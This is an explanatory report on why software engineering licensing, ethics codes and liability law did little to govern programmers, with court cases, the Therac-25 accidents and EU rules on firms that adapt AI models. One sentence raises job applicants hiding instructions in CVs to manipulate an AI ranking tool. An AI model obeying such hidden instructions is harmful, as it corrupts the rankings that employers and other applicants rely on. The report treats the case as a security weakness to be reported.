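The tenth letter arrived in time for NCEES to approve the exam in August 2009. A survey of practitioners helped determine the content. Requirements made up 17.5% of the questions; safety, security and privacy made up 15%; and design made up just under 14%. The rest covered subjects such as testing and maintenance. The first candidates took the exam in April 2013.

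Very few software engineers took the licensing exam. It had 81 candidates in five sittings, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), and NCEES had approved 17 more for April 2018. In April 2017, 15 people took the software exam for the first time, compared with 317 for chemical engineering and 55 for naval architecture. NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018, its board decided to end the software exam after April 2019.

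Some observers had expected far more interest in licensing. *Is Certification the Answer?* (2001) quotes the software author Steve McConnell's forecast that perhaps 5–10% of working programmers would eventually obtain an engineering licence.

Tim Miller, who ran the exams at NCEES, gave two reasons. Software engineering graduates weren't taking the fundamentals exam, so they were unlikely to go on to the second exam. State boards also weren't regulating software engineering, which made it hard to persuade anyone to take the exam.

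The exams probably put some software engineers off getting a licence, but few in Texas thought one was worth having even when no exam was required. Between 1998 and 2006, software engineers there could get a licence based on their experience, and about eight a year did, a few dozen in all. The national exam later attracted about 16 candidates a year from the whole country.

Most chemical engineers are exempt too, and only about 8% had a licence in 2001, yet hundreds a year still took their licensing exam. *Is Certification the Answer?* explains that engineering firms doing serious work need some licensed professional engineers on their staff. A young chemical engineer who might one day have to sign a design therefore has a reason to qualify, and an employer has a reason to pay for it. Software had no comparable requirement for a signature. Employers have little use for a licence that nobody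 outside the company asks to see, so the lack of a legal requirement largely explains their lack of demand.

The speed at which software knowledge changes seems to be a less important reason. An exam on particular programming tools would soon have gone out of date, but requirements, design and testing change more slowly. Knight and Leveson were right that a licence for life is weak evidence of the current competence of someone who qualified in 1970. However, since 2005 Texas has required its licensed engineers to continue their education, and there is no sign that this made the licence more attractive to programmers.

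### Canada and the title "software engineer"

Canada is a useful comparison because its provinces have stricter laws and the American fundamentals exam isn't an obstacle there. To be licensed, a graduate of an accredited software engineering programme needs supervised experience and must pass exams on law and ethics. In British Columbia, anyone who practises software engineering or uses the title must register with the province's regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC.

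Few software engineers have obtained a licence. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Software Engineering Applicants* reports over 700 registered engineers and trainees working in software. The regulator had 45,290 registrants in 2025, according to the Office of the Superintendent of Professional Governance's *Professional Governance Act Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), so less than 2% of them work in software if the first figure is still roughly right. In Ontario, a 2020 task force found the uptake of licences in software engineering to be "close to zero per cent", according to *Making Digital Engineering Licensure a Priority* (2026), a member's submission to the annual meeting of the provincial regulator, PEO.

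One reason is that it's hard to say which software work counts as engineering. British Columbia's regulator, Engineers and Geoscientists BC, applies two conditions. The work must have required a "systematic, disciplined, quantifiable approach", and people must reasonably expect a failure to harm life, health, property, economic interests, public welfare or the environment. The second condition covers a great deal of commercial software, but the first describes a way of working more than a kind of product, so a company can argue that its work didn't require it. The regulator accepts that many software developers probably aren't engineers by this definition and may work without registering, as long as they use another title.

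Checking a job title is much easier than deciding whether someone is practising engineering, and Canada's best-known disputes have been about titles. In the late 1990s, engineering bodies sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for offering a software engineering programme outside its engineering faculty, and the two sides later agreed to mediation. In July 2022, every provincial and territorial regulator signed a letter, quoted by Engineers Canada, stating that nobody without a licence could use the title "software engineer" anywhere in the country.

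By then a test case had begun in Alberta. The provincial regulator, APEGA, had sued Jobber, an Edmonton software company, in December 2021 after it advertised for software engineers, according to The Logic's *Alberta to exempt software engineers from regulatory oversight, ending long-standing conflict*. APEGA also sought an injunction against Getty Images, which operated in Alberta as iStock. Between them, the two companies had many employees with the title "software engineer" but only three with a licence.

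On 6 November 2023 Alberta's government sided with the companies, announcing that it would exempt the title "software engineer" from licensing. Three days later, Justice J.S. Little refused the injunction against them. He found, according to Mondaq's *Software Engineer an Industry Norm or a Professional Designation*, that the employees were using a title that was normal in their industry and were not practising engineering. The government's amendment, which came into force on 7 December, lets anyone use the title without a licence but reserves "Professional Engineer" and "P.Eng." for licence holders.

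APEGA appealed the next day because it feared that the judgment would let unlicensed people in other fields call themselves engineers too (APEGA, 2023). In 2024, the Court of Appeal declined to hear the case because the new law had settled the dispute. It also said that some of the first judge's comments were not essential to the decision and set no precedent.

The limits of the exemption remain unclear. APEGA (2024) maintains that it covers only the exact title "software engineer". The Canadian Bar Association's Alberta branch says in its summary, *Bill 7*, that it extends to any "similar title", and the minister can add more titles by regulation. Either way, the exemption concerns what people call themselves, so an unlicensed person who practises engineering in Alberta still breaks the law. APEGA has said it will enforce that rule, but complains in *Regulating Licensed Software Engineers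 to Protect Public Safety* that the exemption makes software harder to regulate.

Alberta is also replacing its engineering act with a general law on professions, which APEGA (2025) expected to apply to all the affected regulators by early 2027. The exemption will last only if the government carries it over into the new rules.

Other provinces have not yet followed Alberta. British Columbia changed its law in May 2025 to let the government exempt job titles, but the superintendent's report of June 2026 describes an exemption for "software engineer" only as a possible later decision. Meanwhile, the province's regulator has become stricter. In January 2026 it began to act against registered firms that give restricted titles to unregistered staff. Enemark, a lobbyist for Canadian technology firms who wants the province to copy Alberta, says technology companies have received warning letters.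 The Logic reported that Ontario's regulator had given Secoda, a data management company in Toronto, 15 days to remove the title from its website.

A company that receives such a letter can rename its software engineers "software developers" and have them do the same work. This satisfies the rule on titles without making any program safer. The licence could protect the public only if regulators also enforced the rule on practice, which would require them to examine what thousands of programmers do.

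### What a licence would have needed

Parnas pointed out that laws for bridges and other structures require design documents to carry a licensed engineer's seal. In Canada this is called demand-side legislation, because it requires clients to use a licensed engineer. He saw no progress towards similar laws for software.

To make licences necessary, a government would have had to choose particular systems, such as the control software of radiation machines, and forbid anyone to sell or use them without a licensed engineer's signature. It would also have had to end the licensing exemption for company employees who worked on those systems. This need not have affected most programmers. Knight and Leveson asked whether testers, project managers and people who use spreadsheets would all need licences, but in civil engineering only the person who signs needs one. Under such a rule, even McConnell's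 5–10% might have been enough to sign for these systems.

Without an agreed standard for safe software, engineers signing off on software could rely only on their own judgement, and two competent engineers might disagree. The ACM's complaint that software has no equivalent of building codes is therefore more serious for a licence to sign off on software than for one that merely shows basic competence. The engineer would also need access to the design and test results, and enough independence to refuse to sign when an employer wanted to release the product.

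Licensing software engineers would also have required states to recognise one another's licences, because a team may write a program in five states and sell it in fifty, while a bridge stands in one. The law would have had to define which changes need a new signature, because a company may alter its program every week after an engineer has approved it. Fine-tuning raises the same question about AI models.

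## Do codes of ethics change what programmers do?

The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society adopted a joint code of ethics for software engineers in 1999, the same year the ACM's council voted against licensing them. A code is much easier to introduce than a licence, because it needs no new law or exam and members accept it when they join or renew. By 1999 the ACM had been writing codes for more than thirty years.

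### What the codes require

The ACM's council adopted its first guidelines for professional conduct in November 1966, and a fuller code followed in 1972. *Codes of Ethics*, an appendix to a computing textbook, summarises the rules in force before 1992. Members had to consider the health, privacy and general welfare of the public, and accept only work they were qualified to do. The summary lists no duty to report danger, but the IEEE's code of the time required engineers to "speak out against abuses" affecting public safety.

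The ACM's 1972 code listed possible violations and threatened sanctions for them. According to Kremer's university course notes, *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, the ACM and many other societies had difficulty running ethics reviews and came to believe that self-regulation depends mostly on members' own commitment. The ACM's 1992 code therefore put educating members ahead of monitoring them. Members had to avoid harm and report signs of danger in a system, and they might have to "blow the whistle" if their superiors did nothing.

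Kremer also summarises nine cases that illustrate the 1992 code. In one, an employment agency wants software that lists white applicants ahead of others and men ahead of women. The designer should ask why, and refuse to build it if the agency means to discriminate. In another, a tester doubts that her company has tested an inventory system enough, but the company will go out of business if she delays it. If lives were at risk, she clearly should refuse to approve the system. Since they are not, she should at least make sure the client knows about her doubts.

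The employment agency case is easy because the client openly asks for discrimination, and a programmer who wants to follow the code can refuse. Nobody asked for the applicant-ranking tool to mark down parents who had stayed at home with their children, so there was no request to refuse, and programmers can't correct a fault that nobody has noticed.

The joint code of 1999, the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, is more specific about approval. It says that software engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe, and should disclose dangers to the appropriate people or authorities. Its preamble explains that without such details, "the aspirations can become high sounding but empty".

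The current code, which ACM (2018) published after a two-year revision, makes the public good "the paramount consideration". It keeps the duty to report risks and adds a passage calling for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently or not deploy the system. Anyone who lacks the expertise for a job must tell the employer or client.

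Taken literally, these rules would require the twelve-person firm to tell employers that none of its staff has worked on AI safety, and to keep testing the tool after selling it. Both duties are sensible and require no expertise the firm lacks. But the rules apply only if someone at the firm belongs to the ACM or chooses to follow its code.

### Has the ACM disciplined anyone?

As of 2022, ACM could penalize a member who broke its code with anything from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. It could also ban the member from its conferences and publications. If the member contested the case before the full council, three-quarters of the council had to vote for a penalty. These penalties are serious for an academic, whose career depends on publishing, but they might have little effect on a programmer at a company.

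The ACM could also decline a complaint if another organisation had a more substantial interest in it, or if it was already the subject of legal action. Harmful software often leads to a lawsuit or a government investigation, so the ACM could decline many of the worst cases.

The ACM receives only five to ten complaints a year about violations of its code of ethics, according to a 2023 article in its magazine, Communications of the ACM. Two to five of these are within the rules and have enough evidence to investigate. The ACM also receives about 100 complaints a year about publications, for example over plagiarism. It keeps most outcomes confidential, partly to let offenders reform and partly because publicity could lead to defamation suits.

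The ACM made an exception to its usual confidentiality in June 2021. Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles* reports that the council voted unanimously to expel a professor of computer engineering and ban him from ACM publications until 2036. He had repeatedly interfered with the peer review of conference papers, for instance by having a student draft favourable reviews of the student's own paper. So the ACM does enforce its code, but this case concerned research misconduct, not dangerous software. Because cases are normally confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the ACM has ever punished a member for building something harmful, though it investigates so few cases a year that this can't have happened often.

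Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* lists a project to explore applying the ACM's code to non-members, on which the committee had spent $5,000 by June 2024. But a ban from ACM conferences would have little effect on people who adapt models and don't plan to attend those conferences.

### An experiment with the ACM code

A code might still work without punishment if reading it led people to make better decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018) with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States who had at least five years' experience.

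The researchers took most of their scenarios from 82 posts on a programmers' question-and-answer site and the rest from an earlier study of business students. They kept eleven, on subjects such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and reporting problems. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

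The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The table shows two scenarios that resemble well-known scandals. In the first, the developer could write software that behaves differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did to pass emissions inspections. In the second, the developer could copy work data to a personal drive to keep working at home. The percentages come from the paper's response counts.

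| Participants who chose to | Students, with code | Students, without | Professionals, with code | Professionals, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the test-evading software | 17% | 21% | 43% | 38% |
| Copy the data to a personal drive | 0% | 3% | 10% | 11% |

About 40% of the experienced developers were willing to write software to cheat a test, whether or not they had just seen a code of ethics that forbids dishonesty.

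The experiment has several weaknesses. It asked people what they would do and gave them two options, while real decisions seldom come with only two. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general reminder. The samples were small, so although the study rules out a dramatic effect, it could easily have missed a modest one. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code chose the first option, against 50% without it, but even this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing eleven scenarios.

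Research in other fields is more favourable to codes. McNamara and colleagues list six studies, mostly of managers and business students, in which people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no significant effect. They also cite Susan Harrington, who found that codes did little to stop employees from misusing computers. A meta-analysis cited in Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) may explain the disagreement. It found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. The company in the experiment was imaginary, so it could do neither.

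One result suggests that a story about what happened to a company that cheated may well persuade developers more than a general rule against dishonesty. When asked whether the scenarios reminded them of the news, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 students had. However, the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such stories may care more about ethics to begin with.

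### Would principles work as they do in medicine?

By 2019, at least 84 organisations and partnerships had published ethical principles for AI, many of them similar to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt, a researcher at Oxford, argued that principles influence doctors because medicine has four things that AI development lacks: shared aims, a professional history, proven methods for applying principles, and enforceable accountability. The argument applies differently to an employee of a model developer than to someone adapting a model alone, though Mittelstadt treats AI developers mostly as one group.

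Doctors share the aim of improving patients' health and have a legal duty to put patients' interests first. An employee of a model developer owes that kind of loyalty to the company, which may want to release a model before the employee thinks it is safe. Employees can resist together, though. Mittelstadt finds some hope in the staff protests at Google over a Pentagon contract, which the company decided not to renew. An adapter who works alone has no manager to overrule them but loses the whole fee by refusing a job. For the hiring tool, the adapter's client is the employer, and nobody in the chain has a professional duty to put the applicant first.

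Medicine has also long revised its standards after serious failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared history. People at a large developer can at least learn from the company's past incidents and from colleagues who specialise in safety. A lone adapter is more likely to learn from other people's published models, which rarely come with safety notes.

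The lack of proven methods affects the adapter more than the developer. A developer's employee can now test whether a model refuses harmful requests, which makes one principle measurable, but no test can decide what "fair" should mean. An employer may think it fair to reward years of experience, while a parent returning to work may think it unfair to lose points for a career break. Hospitals have ethics committees and a record of past cases to help with such conflicts. A large developer could set up something similar, but the adapter has to choose alone and may not realise there is a choice to make.

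Medicine differs from AI development most in accountability. A doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to practise, and patients can sue for malpractice. A developer's employee can lose their job, but the employer makes that decision and may have wanted the behaviour. The adapter has no employer and probably no professional society. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which builds on Mittelstadt's argument, asks how ethical principles can become rules when there is nobody "on whom" to impose them. A regulator might not even know that the adapter exists.

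These four conditions probably don't matter equally. If codes work when an organisation enforces them, a model developer can meet the most important condition by itself, without waiting for AI development to become a profession. It could promote people who report risks and discipline those who hide them. Mittelstadt recommends paying more attention to the ethics of organisations, as well as licensing the developers of high-risk systems. The argument is therefore less discouraging for large developers than it first seems, but more discouraging for one-person adapters, who have neither a profession nor an organisation to enforce a code.

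### Other uses of a code

Defenders of codes also claim an indirect benefit. An employee who wants to refuse an order or report a danger can point to a published duty instead of a personal opinion. This may help in an argument with a manager, but it doesn't protect anyone's job. At Volkswagen, engineers objected to management about the cheating software but did not go to the authorities. An ACM member who suffers retaliation for a complaint can file another with the ACM, but the ACM has no power over the employer unless the people responsible are also members.

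Codes also influence teaching. *Making a Positive Impact*, an article by the ACM's ethics committee in Communications of the ACM, reports that teachers used the 1992 code to prepare students for the profession and practitioners used it to help make decisions. Other societies have copied the current code, most recently IFIP, an international federation of computing societies. But only 39 of the 105 professionals and 24 of the 63 students in McNamara and colleagues' study knew beforehand that the ACM had a code.

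The ethics committee also mentions the code's use as an aid in legal disputes. A court deciding whether a programmer was careless could look to a code for what the profession expects. The ACM's codes would give it only limited help, because they are short and general. The 2018 code, for instance, requires members to follow "generally accepted best practices", so the court would still need other evidence of what those practices are. Fine-tuning may not have many accepted practices. A court could apply a clear duty more easily. If the twelve-person firm had hidden its lack of expertise from an employer, it would find it hard to excuse breaking the rule that requires disclosure.

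### An oath for AI engineers

Some people want AI engineers to take an oath, as doctors do. In *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, Suskind (2025), a surgeon at the University of Chicago, proposes a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Engineers would promise, among other things, to improve human life, to be open about their training data, and not to build systems that deceive people. They would also ask before each deployment who benefits and who bears the risks.

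The applicant-ranking firm would do well to ask that last question, but other promises would be hard to keep. Engineers would swear not to create tools that nobody can oversee, control or reverse. Read strictly, this forbids releasing any open-weight model, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. A fine-tuner often couldn't fully keep the promise about training data either, because the original developer hasn't published its own. Suskind offers the wording only as a starting point for people who know the field better.

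The proposal includes no penalty for breaking the oath. The 2018 experiment is only weak evidence against it, because swearing an oath in front of one's family and teachers is a much stronger experience than reading a code in an online survey. An oath might strengthen the resolve of a graduate who joins a model developer and later has to object to a release. But people can enter medicine only through medical school, where they take their oath, while someone who learns fine-tuning from an online tutorial would never attend the ceremony.

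## Why were software makers seldom held liable for defects?

An injured person can sue whoever caused the harm, even someone who has no licence and belongs to no professional society. The many programmers who ignored the certificates, exams and codes could therefore still have been held liable, but in the United States they seldom were, at least when the harm was only financial.

A customer with a defective program can sue in contract by arguing that the seller broke a warranty, which is a promise about the product. People without a contract have to sue in tort, the part of the law that includes negligence. Software sellers used licence terms to limit contract claims, and courts narrowed tort claims.

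### Licence terms

The Supreme Court of Washington's decision in *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000) shows how much a licence can take away from a buyer. Mortenson, a construction company, ordered eight copies of Timberline's bidding program in July 1993. In December it used the program to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital, and the same error message appeared 19 times in one day. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway and won the contract, then found that its price was about $1.95 million lower than it had intended. The whole bid was for about $70 million, according to ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In*, so the error was just under 3% of the bid.

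An internal Timberline memo that emerged during the lawsuit described a bug that appeared only when four conditions coincided. The memo was dated 26 May, almost seven weeks before Mortenson's order. Other customers had apparently met the same problem, and some had received a newer version of the software.

The licence limited Timberline's liability to the fee for the program. Mortenson said it had never seen these terms, which Timberline had printed on the disk pouches and inside the manuals. The court held that buyers accept a licence by using the program, whether or not they have read it, and that the cap was not harsh enough to "shock the conscience". It described such clauses as a way of allocating unknown risks, which is a weak argument when the seller knows about the bug. The case ended without a trial, so nobody established whether the bug had caused the low bid.

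Justice Sanders dissented. He thought the contract was complete when Timberline's dealer signed Mortenson's order, so the licence was only a proposal to change it. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had accepted a similar argument in *Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech* (1991). Step-Saver ordered software by telephone and built it into systems for its own customers. It had twice refused to sign terms like those on the software's box. A small firm that builds on an AI model would find this argument hard to use, because it normally accepts the developer's terms online before it gets access.

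Courts did sometimes award buyers large sums when a system never worked as promised. In 1974 Chatlos Systems, a maker of equipment for telephone cables, agreed to acquire a computer from National Cash Register (NCR), which promised that it would perform six functions, including payroll and stock control. By September 1976 the computer could perform fewer than half of them. The trial judge awarded Chatlos $57,152.76 for the difference in value between the system NCR had promised and the one it delivered, and $63,558.16 for consequential losses, such as lost profits and wasted staff time.

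In *Chatlos Systems, Inc. v. National Cash Register Corporation* (1980), the Third Circuit cancelled the second sum because the contract excluded consequential losses. It refused to enforce another clause, which limited NCR's obligation to correcting errors, because NCR had failed to correct them in a reasonable time. The trial judge then recalculated the first sum from the market value of a system that could do everything NCR had promised. The new award was $201,826.50 plus interest, and the Third Circuit upheld it in *Chatlos Systems Inc v. National Cash Register Corporation* (1982). The award was about 4.4 times the basic price of $46,020, though the dissenting judge called it almost five times the purchase price.

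So a clause excluding consequential losses protected a seller only from the losses that a customer suffered by relying on a bad program, but these were nearly all of Mortenson's losses. Under the American sales code that governed both cases, courts presume that it is unfair to limit damages for personal injury from consumer goods, but they do not presume this for commercial losses.

English judges have more freedom to reject these clauses. In Pegler v. Wang, the judge applied a 1977 law on unfair contract terms to test whether a computer supplier's exclusions were reasonable. *Exclusion and Limitation Clauses in IT Contracts*, an article from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, treats the case as a warning to suppliers who oversell their systems.

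### Purely financial loss

Mortenson could not easily avoid the licence by suing for negligence instead. Under the economic loss rule, people who lose only money because of a defective product generally have to rely on their contract. Negligence law mainly covers injuries and damage to other property. The usual justification is that buyers can bargain over financial risks in advance, and that without the rule a single error could make a seller liable to strangers for unlimited sums.

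New York's Appellate Division reached much the same result in 2002. In *Rosenblatt & Co. v. Davidge Data Systems Corp*, it dismissed a customer's negligence claim because the data company owed the customer no duty separate from their contracts.

Courts in some states were more generous to customers. *Computer Malpractice* (Kaner, 1996) describes a clinic in Louisiana that hired Wang Laboratories to repair its computer. Wang's employee used the clinic's last backup disk and corrupted it, destroying five years of medical and accounting records. The contract capped the damages, and the clinic failed to prove gross negligence, which would have lifted the cap. But the court allowed a claim for ordinary negligence to continue.

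The financial-loss rule is hardest on people who have no contract. An applicant whom the ranking tool unfairly rejects may lose a year's wages, but has no physical injury and no agreement with the twelve-person firm or the model's developer. They can't sue for a broken warranty and would usually lose a negligence claim, so any claim would have to rest on another law, such as a ban on discrimination.

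### Is software a product?

The financial-loss rule doesn't apply to someone physically injured by a program, but that person may have to argue over whether the program is a product or a service. American law often imposes strict liability on the maker of a defective product, so the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Service providers are normally liable only if they were negligent. A program can look like either, since a company may sell identical copies to thousands of customers or spend a year writing a program for one.

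Courts faced a similar question in contract cases, where warranties depend on whether the customer bought goods or a service. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register Corp* (1979), a federal district court in New Jersey treated a computer system as goods, even though the deal included months of programming. An Indiana court decided in 1986 that writing software for one client was a service. It saw the client as more like someone consulting a lawyer than someone "buying seed corn, soap, or cam shafts" (Tobey, *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, 2018). In Mortenson's case, both sides agreed that the law of goods applied, so the court didn't have to decide.

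None of these rulings settled whether strict liability applies to software. The uncertainty helped defendants, because victims had to persuade a court that it does before they could argue about the defect. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive removes much of the doubt by explicitly covering software.

### "Computer malpractice"

Chatlos also tried to sue NCR for malpractice, as a patient might sue a doctor. Courts judge malpractice by the customary care standard, comparing the defendant's work with accepted practice in the profession. Malpractice claims appealed to customers, according to Kaner, a lawyer who also worked in software quality, because courts generally don't let professionals limit their liability for malpractice by contract. A successful claim could therefore have bypassed the licence terms. Customers could also sometimes sue for malpractice after the deadline for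 other claims had passed. This may be partly why the customer in *Triangle Underwriters Inc v. Honeywell Inc* called two of its claims "computer malpractice", though the trial court dismissed the whole case as too late.

The judge in the Chatlos case declined "to create a new tort", writing in a footnote that work doesn't carry greater liability just because it is technically complex and important to business. Many later courts quoted this footnote.

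The same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, gave a fuller explanation in *Hospital Computer Systems, Inc. v. Staten Island Hosp* (1992), where a hospital had accused its software supplier of malpractice. The judge reasoned that clients trust professionals more than they trust ordinary sellers because licensing and professional codes hold professionals to higher standards. Without such standards, neither the extra trust nor the extra liability is justified. Programmers' failure to become a profession thus protected them in court. If a professional society had made its code binding on all programmers, it would have exposed them to malpractice suits.

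Kaner found between one and five successful malpractice cases in the United States, depending on the definition of malpractice. The clearest was the Indiana case of 1986. The software company had claimed skills it knew it lacked, and the court held it to the standard it had advertised. In 1989 a federal appeals court upheld a claim against the accountants Ernst & Whinney, who had helped a client choose a computer system. The court could judge them by their own written guidelines, which included standards from the accountancy profession. Tobey adds a Delaware ruling from 2002, but also cites a federal judge who concluded in 2014 that the "overwhelming majority" of courts had rejected such claims.

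Tobey, also a lawyer, expected AI to change this. When software replaces a doctor's judgement, a court may look to the people who made it as the responsible humans. Tobey also saw signs that software was becoming a profession, but one of them, the national licensing exam, no longer exists. The argument about replacing professionals is stronger. Kaner points out that people who give bad medical or legal advice can face a malpractice claim even if they are not doctors or lawyers. In 1985 the American tax authority decided that it could treat the author of a tax program as a tax preparer if the program did more than mechanical work. An adapter that sells a medical chatbot may therefore be more likely to face malpractice claims than one that sells a hiring tool, since recruiters generally need no licence. The legal scholar Bryan Choi has argued more broadly for applying malpractice law to software.

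### When software injured people

Licence terms and the financial-loss rule give a software maker much less protection when patients are injured. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons so quickly that the software mishandled the correction. Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads of radiation instead of 180. He died five months later. Within three weeks of his accident the same thing happened to another patient at the clinic, who died in May.

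AECL's engineers had borrowed parts of the software from an older machine, the Therac-20. After the deaths, a physicist in Chicago found that the same error had been blowing fuses on a Therac-20 used for teaching. The Therac-25 relied on software for many safety checks that hardware had traditionally performed in such machines, so the borrowed code was far more dangerous there than in the Therac-20. The engineers could therefore learn little about the risk from the code's record in the older machine.

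Patients injured by the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine received settlements from its maker, AECL. The first patient, a woman in Georgia, lost a breast and the use of an arm, and sued in autumn 1985. Her lawyer recalls in CCNR's *Fatal Dose* that AECL answered few of his written questions and settled once he demanded to interview its staff under oath. One programmer had written the software, and in a lawsuit over one of the accidents, AECL's employees could not describe his education or experience. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, the parties settled before lawyers could question the programmer.

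Settlements like these compensate victims, but other companies can't learn from them what a careful maker should have done. Other hospitals didn't learn of the danger from them either. In February 1986, AECL wrote to a hospital in Washington State that its machine could not have burned a patient and that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although AECL already knew about a suspected overdose in Ontario. The American medical regulator, the FDA, declared the machine defective that May and made AECL revise its repair plan several times.

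The FDA itself had been poorly informed. Manufacturers had to report serious injuries, but hospitals did not until the law changed in 1990. Congress's auditors found that the agency knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures that occurred in hospitals.

### Was this a reasonable way to divide the risk?

Defenders of the licence terms argue that they keep software cheap. A company that sells a bidding program can't tell which customer will use it for a $70 million hospital. If it had to cover every customer's losses, it would have to charge all of them for the risk, including builders who bid for garages. Customers know how much depends on the result and can check it or buy insurance. Mortenson's conduct supports this argument, since the company submitted its bid after 19 error messages. The argument is even stronger for open-source software, because volunteers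 who give their code away have no revenue to pay damages with.

Critics reply that the losses fall on people who can do little to prevent them. Mortenson could not inspect Timberline's code, while Timberline could have warned every customer about the bug by letter. Because of the cap, Timberline risked only the licence fee by keeping quiet. In least-cost-avoider terms, both companies had a cheap precaution available, but the law gave only Mortenson a strong reason to take it. The defence fails altogether for the rejected applicant, who didn't choose the tool and gained nothing from its low price.

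The historical evidence doesn't show whether stricter liability would have made software reliable sooner or driven small producers out. Weikers (1988), in *Computer Malpractice and Other Legal Problems*, cites an estimate that as many as 40% of all systems failed at one point in the industry's early years, so customers bore many losses. Software later became much more reliable with little pressure from the courts, and Hoare credited company practice for most of that improvement. The dissenting judge in 1982 feared that awards like the one to Chatlos would significantly affect the "burgeoning computer industry". The industry kept growing, but a single award of about $200,000 is weak evidence of what broad liability would do.

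### Moving duties back to the makers

In its March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, the Biden administration proposed a law to make software companies liable for insecure products. The law would have stopped companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, while protecting those that followed recognised security practices. The duty would have fallen on companies that sell finished products, not on the volunteers who write open-source components. Congress had passed no such law when Biden left office in January 2025.

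The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, divides duties in a similar way but relies mainly on regulators for enforcement. It came into force on 10 December 2024 (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The Cyber Resilience Act*, 2024). The duty to report security problems began on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026), and most other duties apply from December 2027 (*The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, a guide by the law firm BCLP).

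The Act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, divides the work as follows:

| Party | Duties |
|---|---|
| Maker of a finished product | Meet the security requirements, check the components it uses, assess and document the product before sale, and report serious problems |
| Company that sells a component separately | The same duties for the component |
| Open-source steward, an organisation that supports a project without being its manufacturer | Have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators, and report problems as far as it is involved |
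| Importer or distributor that puts its own name on a product | The main duties of a manufacturer |
| Anyone else who substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others | The main duties of a manufacturer, for the part the change affects or for the whole product if its overall security is affected |

Component makers have their own duties because the Act's definition of a product, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, includes components that a company places on the market separately. A company that uses a free component has to check it and can't pass that duty to the steward, though the Commission may set up voluntary security attestations to make checking easier. The Act thus addresses the worry about open source by giving most of the work to the company that sells the finished product.

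Makers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product, or that a severe security incident has occurred. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains the later steps. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours of the discovery, and a final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available or, for an incident, within a month of the fuller notification. The maker reports once, through a single online platform, and authorities in the other affected countries normally receive the information too. Such a system would have made it harder for AECL to tell one hospital that nothing similar had happened elsewhere.

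But the duty to report covers only security. Timberline's bug gave wrong prices without any attacker, so the duty would not have applied. The hiring tool could also meet the Act's requirements and still mark down parents for career breaks. But if applicants hid instructions in their CVs to manipulate the rankings, the firm might have to report this as an exploited weakness.

The Act would probably apply to the firm if it sold version C as a program for employers to install. As the maker of a finished product, the firm would then have to check the open-weight model inside it, even though it can't see the original training data. The Act's requirements for someone who only publishes a model's weights are less clear, because the definition of software quoted by BCLP is the part of a system that "consists of computer code", and weights are numbers that code uses.

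## Which legal duties does a firm take on today when it adapts a model?

Like the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's AI Act of 2024 can give a maker's duties to someone who modifies a product. But it has separate rules for AI models and for the systems people build from them. Under both sets of rules, the party with these duties is called the provider. An adapter can become the provider of a system because of what the system is for, and the provider of a model because of how much computing power it used to change the model.

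### Becoming the provider of a high-risk system

The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products and systems for a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Article 25, which the Commission publishes with this year's amendments in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, makes a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

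1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

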